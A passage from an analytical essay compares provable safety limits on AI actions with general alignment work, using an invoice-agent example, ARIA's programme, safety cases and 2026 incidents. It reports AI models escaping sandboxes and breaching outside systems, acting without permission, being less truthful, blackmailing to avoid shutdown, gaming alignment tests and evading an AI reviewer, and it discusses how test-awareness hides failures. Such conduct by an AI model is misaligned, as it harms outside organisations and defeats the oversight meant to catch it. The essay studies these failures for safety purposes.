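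Some of the dispute is about how strong a guarantee has to be. Dickson took the advocates to be promising failure rates of zero. Ammann answers that a proof can also establish an upper limit on risk, such as a 1% chance that part of a machine overheats. Dickson responds that 1% isn't good enough when a single failure could release a biological weapon. The ε + δ bound supports his point. To guarantee a risk of at most one in a million, people would have to be at least 99.9999% sure of the world model, and it is hard to see what evidence about biology could justify that confidence.

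Hatfield-Dodds's most important objection is that advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when they argue that proofs are feasible, but about powerful general-purpose AI when they argue that proofs are important. Ammann answers that narrow applications can still reduce the danger from general AI. If engineers secured power grids, water supplies and critical software, a hostile AI would have fewer ways to do harm, even if nobody could prove anything about the AI itself. This is a good reason to pursue context-specific proofs, but making the AI itself behave safely would still require other methods.

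Hatfield-Dodds also called the framework "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects, the largest of them in Britain, would soon test it.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has given £59 million to Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple designed and first directed. Dalrymple planned to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act only if there was a proof that the AI met a safety specification. AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Other AI models would search for proofs, and a small, verified program would check them.

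He set out to disprove three common doubts: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI trained to meet such a specification couldn't compete with ordinary AI, and that nobody would use one even if it could. He aimed to finish with a demonstration of an AI with proven safety limits outperforming existing practice in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

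The larger hope was that governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such gatekeepers. Dalrymple estimated that this could work if the approach made the world safe from rogue AIs in less than 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a major part of the plan, an £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine-learning side of the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the organisation was meant to develop would soon appear anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

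ARIA later also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that work was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had turned out to be wrong. Projects from the first round continued. One project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now working with companies to test AI tools.

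Ammann took over as director and published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million to open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It will start with cybersecurity and move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

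These changes are weak evidence about whether the original idea would have worked. ARIA stopped the machine-learning work for reasons of timing and strategy before anyone had tried it at full scale, so the cancellation doesn't show that the proofs were impossible. It also doesn't resolve the doubts about specification, cost and adoption in physical systems. ARIA says it is starting with cybersecurity because the need is urgent and software gives faster feedback. Both reasons are sensible, though critics would add that cybersecurity is also the easier problem. DARPA's HACMS programme had already succeeded there, and it is where proofs depend least on a model of the physical world.

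The new plan still depends partly on general alignment. Ammann writes that how much AI can help with formal methods "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". A proof checker can't detect that an AI has subtly written a specification to permit something harmful. People have to catch that, and under the plan small teams would supervise very large numbers of agents. Better-aligned agents would leave those teams with fewer such problems to find.

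Dalrymple has changed direction too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he calls his former self "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". He has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5% and turned towards moral philosophy and the idea of coalitions of aligned AIs.

By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight-week rounds of work, after which a separate team attacks each system. This is a useful test because an attacker who gets in without contradicting the theorem has found something its assumptions left out. ARIA hadn't yet announced which teams it had chosen in its earlier cybersecurity call, or that any grid, supply chain or clinical trial was running under a proven limit on harm.

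## Checking that the assumptions hold once the system is in use

An attacker can get past a proven system by making one of the proof's assumptions false, but an ordinary business decision can also make one false. Suppose the finance department gives the invoice agent a company credit card. The payment program still never sends out more than £100,000 a day, as the company proved, but the agent can now spend money that the program doesn't count. The company therefore has to keep checking the proof's assumptions for as long as it uses the agent.

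### A checking procedure

The company first needs a list of assumptions. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. They usually put the parts they control inside and treat everything else as surroundings. If the boundary is too tight, nobody deals with some of the risks the engineers are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they can't control. The invoice company's boundary would include the payment program, the approved list and the agent's permissions, but not the bank or the suppliers.

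To find the assumptions, the company can go through the proof line by line and ask which facts each line relies on. For example, the induction works only if the program finishes one request before it starts the next. Each assumption then needs a check before launch, a further check during use if it can change, and a safe fallback in case it fails:

| Assumption | Before launch | During use | Fallback |
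|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the payment program | Look for every card, login and direct debit that can move money | Compare the bank's records with the program's every hour | The bank blocks the account |
| The agent can't edit the approved list | Try to edit it with the agent's own login | Send an alert when anyone changes the list | Stop payments and restore the last list a person checked |
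| The bank makes each payment once, for the right amount | Make test payments | The same hourly comparison | Stop payments and call the bank |
| The running program is the one in the proof | Compare the two files | Compare them again at every restart | The program doesn't start |
| The program handles one request at a time | Send many requests at once | Look for overlaps in the log | Stop payments until engineers fix the queue |

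An hourly check leaves a gap. Suppose the agent can spend £5,000 a minute by card, and blocking the account takes 10 minutes once someone notices. The most the company can lose before the block is:

$$5000 \times (60 + 10) = 350{,}000$$

This is three and a half times the proven limit. Asking the bank to cap the card at £1,000 would help more than checking twice as often.

The fallback has to work even when an assumption has failed. Telling the payment program to stop paying doesn't affect the card, so the first row of the table relies on the bank. OpenAI built a similar emergency stop, which can halt a research task's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each task having a working off switch.

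But someone has to give the order first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure as it stood in August. The company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. So an hour could pass before the 35-second shutdown began. OpenAI has since automated part of this. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

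Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

Even after these checks, some doubt remains about each assumption. If five assumptions each have a 1% chance of being false, there is up to a 5% chance that the proof doesn't apply. This chance is the δ in the ε + δ bound.

### How assumptions become false

New tools and permissions are easy to overlook, because the person who grants them may never have seen the proof. An administrator might give the invoice agent access to the supplier database so it can look up phone numbers, without noticing that the same access lets it change bank details. The company can guard against this by having its permission system block any change until the person who keeps the list of assumptions approves it.

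A model update can't break the payment limit, because the proof covers every possible output of any model, even a model that rewrites itself. But an update can invalidate evidence from tests of the old model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, about GPT-6.1 Astra. She said the model was less truthful than its predecessor in telling users what it had done, and that it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. If it hadn't, a customer who had measured how often the older model asked permission would have had to repeat the measurement on the new one.

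A better model can also expose existing weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox, whereas a new model that could work for very long periods often kept trying. The sandbox had seemed adequate because the earlier models gave up. During one test, the new model published its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only in the company's internal chat.

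OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the model's failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the overall result isn't. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

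Sometimes the system stays the same but people start relying on it for something else. Staff who hear that the invoice agent is "proved safe" may stop reading the invoices, although the proof never covered fraudulent bills from approved suppliers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, warn that AI systems may become so embedded in their social surroundings that the real boundary of the system is wider than engineers expected. To reduce this risk, the company can state what the proof leaves out wherever it states what the proof covers, and periodically check whether anyone still reads the invoices.

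Combining proven parts can also break the assumptions behind a proof. Suppose the company adds a second agent to register new suppliers, and proves that this agent adds an account to the approved list only when a colleague asks for it. If the second agent counts the invoice agent as a colleague, the invoice agent can get any account onto the list by asking. Both proofs are correct, but the first holds only if the invoice agent has no way to change the list. Even two copies of the payment program, each with its own counter, would together allow payments of £200,000 a day.

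### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI companies found that some of their own test and training settings weren't what they had believed.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing. OpenAI had relied heavily on the false assumption that the models couldn't get out of their sandbox. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual guardrails because the company had intended them to stay inside. When the assumption failed, outsiders were therefore exposed to models without those guardrails.

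OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, designed so that one compromised component alone doesn't give a model internet access. It also extended its monitoring, which hadn't covered every training and test run that used tools, and paused some training for two weeks.

The same kind of assumption failed again on 20 September, when a model in training gained access to the internet from a setting OpenAI believed was cut off from it. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says it paused frontier training until 1 October and had teams of AI agents attack its research systems to find weaknesses. The models now train on a stored copy of the web.

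The agents' findings show how hard it is to be sure that a complex setting is isolated. Business Standard reports that after July, OpenAI kept a few outside connections it needed for purposes such as logging, and its agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services. OpenAI also says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors detecting it. Both statements can be true, because a monitor can catch an escape that the sandbox doesn't prevent. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

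Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, which were less isolated from the outside world than the company had assumed. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* adds that Anthropic has disclosed a series of unintended actions by Claude affecting outside organisations, some involving US government websites. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy.

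These incidents raise doubts about relying on context-specific proofs. A proof would have needed the same facts about the setting, and capable engineers got those facts wrong twice in about two months. The incidents don't refute any proof, since OpenAI describes its isolation in terms of layers and simulated attacks rather than theorems.

They are just as awkward for anyone who would rather rely on general alignment. Training and testing are deployment contexts too, since the models run code and use tools during both, and developers can rely on alignment least in these settings. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Even if that training eventually produced a perfectly aligned model, outsiders would need some other protection until it was complete.

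OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident showed it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It says it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains access to more things. IANS reports that OpenAI also now requires the limits on an agent to hold even when the agent makes sustained attempts to break them, which is the same requirement that proofs about the action boundary start from.

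### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and engineers now also write them for cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings. A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. The invoice company's might begin like this:

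- Main claim: the agent can't pay out more than £100,000 in a day.
  - The payment program enforces its limits. Evidence: the proof by induction.
  - Every payment goes through the program. Evidence: a search for other ways to pay, and hourly comparisons with the bank's records.
  - The running program is the one in the proof. Evidence: a comparison of the files at every restart.

The proof supports only the first of the smaller claims. The company can be no more confident in the main claim than it is in the search for other ways to pay, so giving a probability would be more honest than saying "can't".

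*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The developer describes the whole system and its setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts, estimates the risk from each, and finally looks for ways the parts could cause harm together. The last step would catch the problem with the agent that registers suppliers. The developer must show that the probability of catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

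The paper groups the arguments a developer can use into four categories:

- Inability: the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- Control: the AI couldn't cause one given the restrictions around it.
- Trustworthiness: the AI could cause one but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge that the system is safe.

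Proofs about the action boundary belong in the control category. They also help with a difficulty Clymer et al. point out, that testers must be about as good at finding attacks as real attackers and the AI itself. The payment proof already covers every attack that goes through the payment program, so testers can spend their time looking for ways to bypass the program.

General alignment falls under trustworthiness, where Clymer et al. see two main obstacles. Conditions in use may differ from those in testing, and some inputs that cause disaster may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2026 that gives some support to the first concern, arguing that tests with single prompts may not reveal how models behave in real situations.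 Inability arguments, by contrast, stop working once models become capable enough. None of the 16 example arguments in Clymer et al.'s 2024 paper got full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby would put nearly all the effort into the system around the model. They distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and call the alignment of opaque models intractable. They would have engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and check its outputs from outside while it runs. This works very well for the invoice agent because ordinary code can do the checking.

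A checker works less well when the output is hard to judge. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the checker may then have to be another AI, which they say should be different from the main model and demonstrably more reliable. But someone has to show that this AI behaves as intended on untested inputs, which is the problem they hoped to avoid. They also recommend that regulation target the deployed system and its application, but "deployed" needs to be read broadly, because the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

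### Safety throughout a system's life

Before these incidents, Feakins, Habli and Morgan had criticised AI safety cases for paying too little attention to development (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, March 2026). They argued that researchers borrowed the term from safety engineering but left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when development begins and update it until the system goes out of service, whereas most AI safety cases address only whether a finished model is safe to release.

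They compare this with aircraft, where an engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only a small part of the argument for its safety. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has only the equivalent of the test flights. Clymer and colleagues said their framework could be adapted to decisions about training, but they concentrated on deployment. The incidents support the criticism, since a safety case that began at release would have come too late to prevent them.

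Feakins et al. also warn of "paper safety", in which people fill in the safety case as a form to justify a decision they have already made. This is a real danger. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft crashed, an official review recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer et al. suggest having outside experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, as if the AI were on trial. Feakins et al. object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. That is a reason to be cautious about the format, but it doesn't show that only the developer should look for gaps.

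OpenAI took up the idea two months after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities add complexity that makes AI systems hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

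The guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the measures include no longer rewarding models for cheating, tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test, and having AI models attack the sandboxes. Developers are also expected to keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and to pause a run automatically after a serious alert. Unlike the payment proof, almost all of this provides evidence that people have to weigh.

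The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, so they have the opposite gap from the work that Feakins et al. criticised. OpenAI had gone further by October, making large-scale attacks by its own agents part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed, and in November it said a model needs a safety review before each new stage. thezvi thought the September proposals might not be enough, but would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

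### Who can require the checks

Some laws set duties according to a product's intended use. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer must state the intended purpose, provide clinical evidence for it, and keep monitoring the product after it goes on sale. The regulation normally wouldn't cover a language model in a general chatbot, but it would cover the same model in a product sold to diagnose skin cancer. The EU AI Act similarly bans some uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's broader duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 or later.

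Other laws impose duties based on the model itself. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of what the models are used for. All of these developers must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company responds to this law and to the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used internally that might evade oversight.

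A law based on intended use fits context-specific proofs better because it makes the manufacturer state a purpose and produce evidence for it. A law based on the model can apply during training, before anyone has decided what the model is for. None of these laws requires a formal proof.

Outside checks of how models are developed are still mostly voluntary. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, recognises that risks now appear during development, but says the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its work from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

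Critics told NPR that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI will also remove confidential information before the assessors publish. The company says it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. This access matters because employees often know about a connection or permission missing from the list of assumptions.

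The invoice company would probably have no legal duty to check its list. But its bank, insurer or auditors could require the checks as a condition of doing business with it, and they could ask for the hourly comparisons as well as the proof.

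## Making models safer in general without perfection

The invoice company's proof and checks cover only the failures somebody thought of. Suppose an approved supplier emails to say thieves have taken over its bank account, and asks the company to hold all payments until Monday. The agent has a £4,000 invoice from that supplier due today. Paying it breaks no rule, because the account is on the approved list and the amount is below the limit. The thieves will get the money unless the model connects the email with the invoice and waits.

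Defenders of general alignment have cases like this in mind. They want models that behave well in situations nobody listed, and they don't need perfection for that. Carlsmith points out that an AI doesn't have to be safe on every dangerous input anyone could devise, only on the ones it will actually meet. The goal is then no longer a statement about all situations but a sum that developers try to keep small:

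$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{x} P(x)\,h(x)$$

Here P(x) is the probability that situation x comes up in use, and h(x) is the average harm the model causes there. A situation that never comes up adds nothing to the sum. Developers can reduce it by making failures rarer or milder, without proving anything about the failures that remain.

A few terms can dominate the sum, though, if the harm is extreme. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, believes that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, according to Transformer. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try", which is a good reason to work on alignment even if nobody can make it perfect. But 7% is 70 times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable threshold for catastrophe. By that threshold, the most powerful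 models could still be far too dangerous after a great deal of progress.

### Good behaviour where nobody can test it

Developers can't measure the worst terms in the sum directly. Carlsmith uses "dangerous inputs" for situations that give an AI a real chance of successful rogue behaviour, such as escaping human control. Developers can't test whether a model would refuse such a chance by offering it one, because a failed test would be a disaster. They have to train and test on safe inputs and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this challenge "generalization without room for mistakes".

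People sometimes get things right without first testing them in the situation that matters. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance, and engineers got the moon landing right on the first try. This is harder with AI for several reasons. Even on a safe input, people may be unable to tell whether an AI behaved well, for example if it took many complicated actions in a field they don't understand. They may see that it behaved badly but fail to fix it, as still happens with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Some situations can't be staged in advance, such as a world in which someone has really cured cancer. The AI may also fake good behaviour, and its inner workings are mostly opaque.

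Carlsmith outlines a solution in four steps. Developers first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, then make sure it isn't faking compliance. Next, they study what else might change when it receives dangerous inputs, and finally they check that its instructions rule out rogue behaviour. He thinks the last step may be comparatively easy, since most reasonable instructions already forbid sabotage or seizing power. The other steps each involve deep problems, and he isn't sure the outline counts as a plan.

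Carlsmith is hopeful partly because people can run so many experiments on an AI. If a model blackmails someone in a test, researchers can quickly rerun the scene many times, changing one detail at a time, until they find what triggers the blackmail. Psychologists can't do this with people. Carlsmith imagines a button that developers could press after each change in training to see a summary of the model's behaviour on every safe input. He thinks AIs may soon go through much more behavioural testing than people do, even people in positions of great trust.

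This is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof that an AI is safe but trusts an accountant after two interviews. Hubinger, writing as evhub, makes a similar comparison and finds it close to a toss-up whether he would prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection or what a typical person would. Carlsmith adds, however, that the standard that ultimately matters is knowing a model well enough to trust it with the options it will have, rather than knowing it as well as people know each other. A flaw in a popular model reaches every company that uses it, so it can do more harm than one dishonest accountant.

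### Work that no list of permitted actions covers

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his heart medicine now that he feels better. The chatbot's only action is to send him text, and the operator can't block that without disabling the chatbot. The danger is entirely in what the answer says, and harmful advice, like manipulation, has no agreed formal definition. Bad research can also look like good research. An AI may write a subtly flawed safety analysis just by editing a file it has permission to edit. For this kind of work, people have to rely on tests, review and the model's dispositions.

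Good dispositions can also help when a boundary fails. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) re-examines the misconfigured tests in which Claude models got into outside systems, and adds a fourth case to the three already disclosed. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that recognised it had reached a stranger's computer and stopped would have limited the damage, however the sandbox was configured. The cases are an imperfect test of alignment because Claude had been misinformed about where it was. But no one had planned for the situation, and little other than the model's own judgement could have stopped it.

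### Progress and setbacks

Jan Leike makes the optimistic case in his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, arguing that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". In early 2025 he was nervous enough about alignment to write a memo inside Anthropic. Companies were training models much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which produced a Claude model that frequently cheated on programming tests and OpenAI models that often lied. Most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

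Leike reports that Anthropic's models improved a lot in six months. His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI tries to get the model under test to misbehave in a given scenario, such as acting as a shopping assistant for the dark web or facing a shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people. Another AI judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. One problem, which Leike calls agentic misalignment, fell to "essentially 0" after Anthropic added targeted training data, and it stayed there.

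He concludes that simple interventions work very well. In a footnote he adds that they work just as well for making models worse, and that an evil version of Claude would be pretty easy to make. A model's good dispositions therefore protect people only while someone responsible controls its training.

The trend continued with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model got the best scores so far on the company's audit, which now covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, though it says the testing still has limits.

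Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Both results may have the same cause, since a model that is more willing to help will also help some people with malicious aims.

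A better score also didn't make Anthropic more confident overall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, had raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because four real incidents in its cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. The estimate stayed at "low" even though Opus 5.5 set a record on the audit. Anthropic evidently learned something from those incidents that it hadn't learned from thousands of simulated scenarios.

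Almost all of this evidence comes from the company that sells the model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but looked at how much the model could speed up AI research. METR says its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment. METR also reviewed Anthropic's wider argument about misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe that review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

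OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows that alignment can also get worse from one version to the next. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing its tasks. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", in which a model stops before the work is done. But a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also ignore limits on what it is allowed to do. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Saachi Jain told reporters "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

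The invoice company would face the same choice, because an agent that asks a manager about every small discrepancy wastes the manager's time, and one that never asks will sometimes pay the thieves. Still, imperfect tests found the problem before the model reached the public, and OpenAI cancelled a launch because of them. That counts in favour of general alignment work, even though the training went wrong.

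### AI systems that do alignment research

If simple interventions work, AI systems may be able to find them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for such interventions. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, and trying them on small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters). Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor.

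Chen et al. scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that improves from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none on another, its geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on only some of the tests. Chen et al. also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept another test hidden from the agents.

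For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. This is modest evidence on Carlsmith's question of whether good behaviour extends beyond the cases used in training. The result depended on using a variety of tests, because agents that optimised a single test found nothing that generalised.

The improvements were far from complete. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the full system closed less than a third of the gap.

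Chen et al. also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen et al. acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 needed about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples to get the early model to 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, so part of the 65% may reflect training to the test rather than better alignment.

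Chen et al. caught some agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score better by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated the test, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying very hard to hide, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

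The study covers failures that people already know how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues worry about the rest of alignment research, much of which requires judgements that are hard to check. Automated researchers could produce a convincing safety argument with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then release a dangerous model believing they had aligned it.

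Leike is more optimistic. He says people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. That model can then work on aligning its successors. He expects people to be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field. A commenter on his post objects that human scientists correct one another's mistakes because different groups make different ones, whereas copies of one model would tend to share blind spots. The commenter adds that the copies' questionable judgements would be spread through every plot and piece of code, so nobody could simply pick them out to check.

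Leike concedes that current alignment work is on "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. He also says that his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks without a clear right answer. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of task, so the 2025 results don't settle their disagreement with Leike.

### What tests can miss

A few thousand scenarios are a tiny sample of what people will ask a model to do. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to them either, because auditors choose scenarios to provoke bad behaviour instead of drawing them at random from real use. The results are useful for comparing two models, but they don't measure how often either will fail for ordinary customers.

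Searching records of what models have already done can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of its four incidents. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The scale of the second search is reassuring, but it could also have missed incidents, since the first search had looked reasonable too.

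Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise fails at rate f. The testers will then measure:

$$\text{measured failure rate} = (1 - q)\,f$$

If a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves well in those, a true failure rate of 1% will look like 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate will be zero however badly it behaves in use.

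Leike's evidence suggests that this effect was small for Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed a set of training data that it found was making the model more aware of being tested. If awareness had been hiding bad behaviour, the model's scores should have got worse. Instead, the final model was less aware and less misaligned. This is fairly strong evidence about one model, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

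Anthropic remains cautious about its newer models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misbehaviour which appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

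Even accurately measured error rates can mislead, because a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long task. In Garman's example, an agent that fails at 0.1% of its steps has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure, assuming failures are independent. For a 99% chance of completing them all without a failure, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower.

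The calculation overstates the risk in many real tasks. If the agent fixes nine out of ten errors before they do any damage, the effective error rate falls to 0.01% and the chance of a run without damage rises to about 90%. Errors may also come in batches. If they always came in batches of ten, the same 0.1% error rate would leave about 90% of runs clean, but the bad runs would contain ten errors each. The second case is worse for anyone who could cope with one mistake but not ten at once.

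### The two routes on the invoice agent

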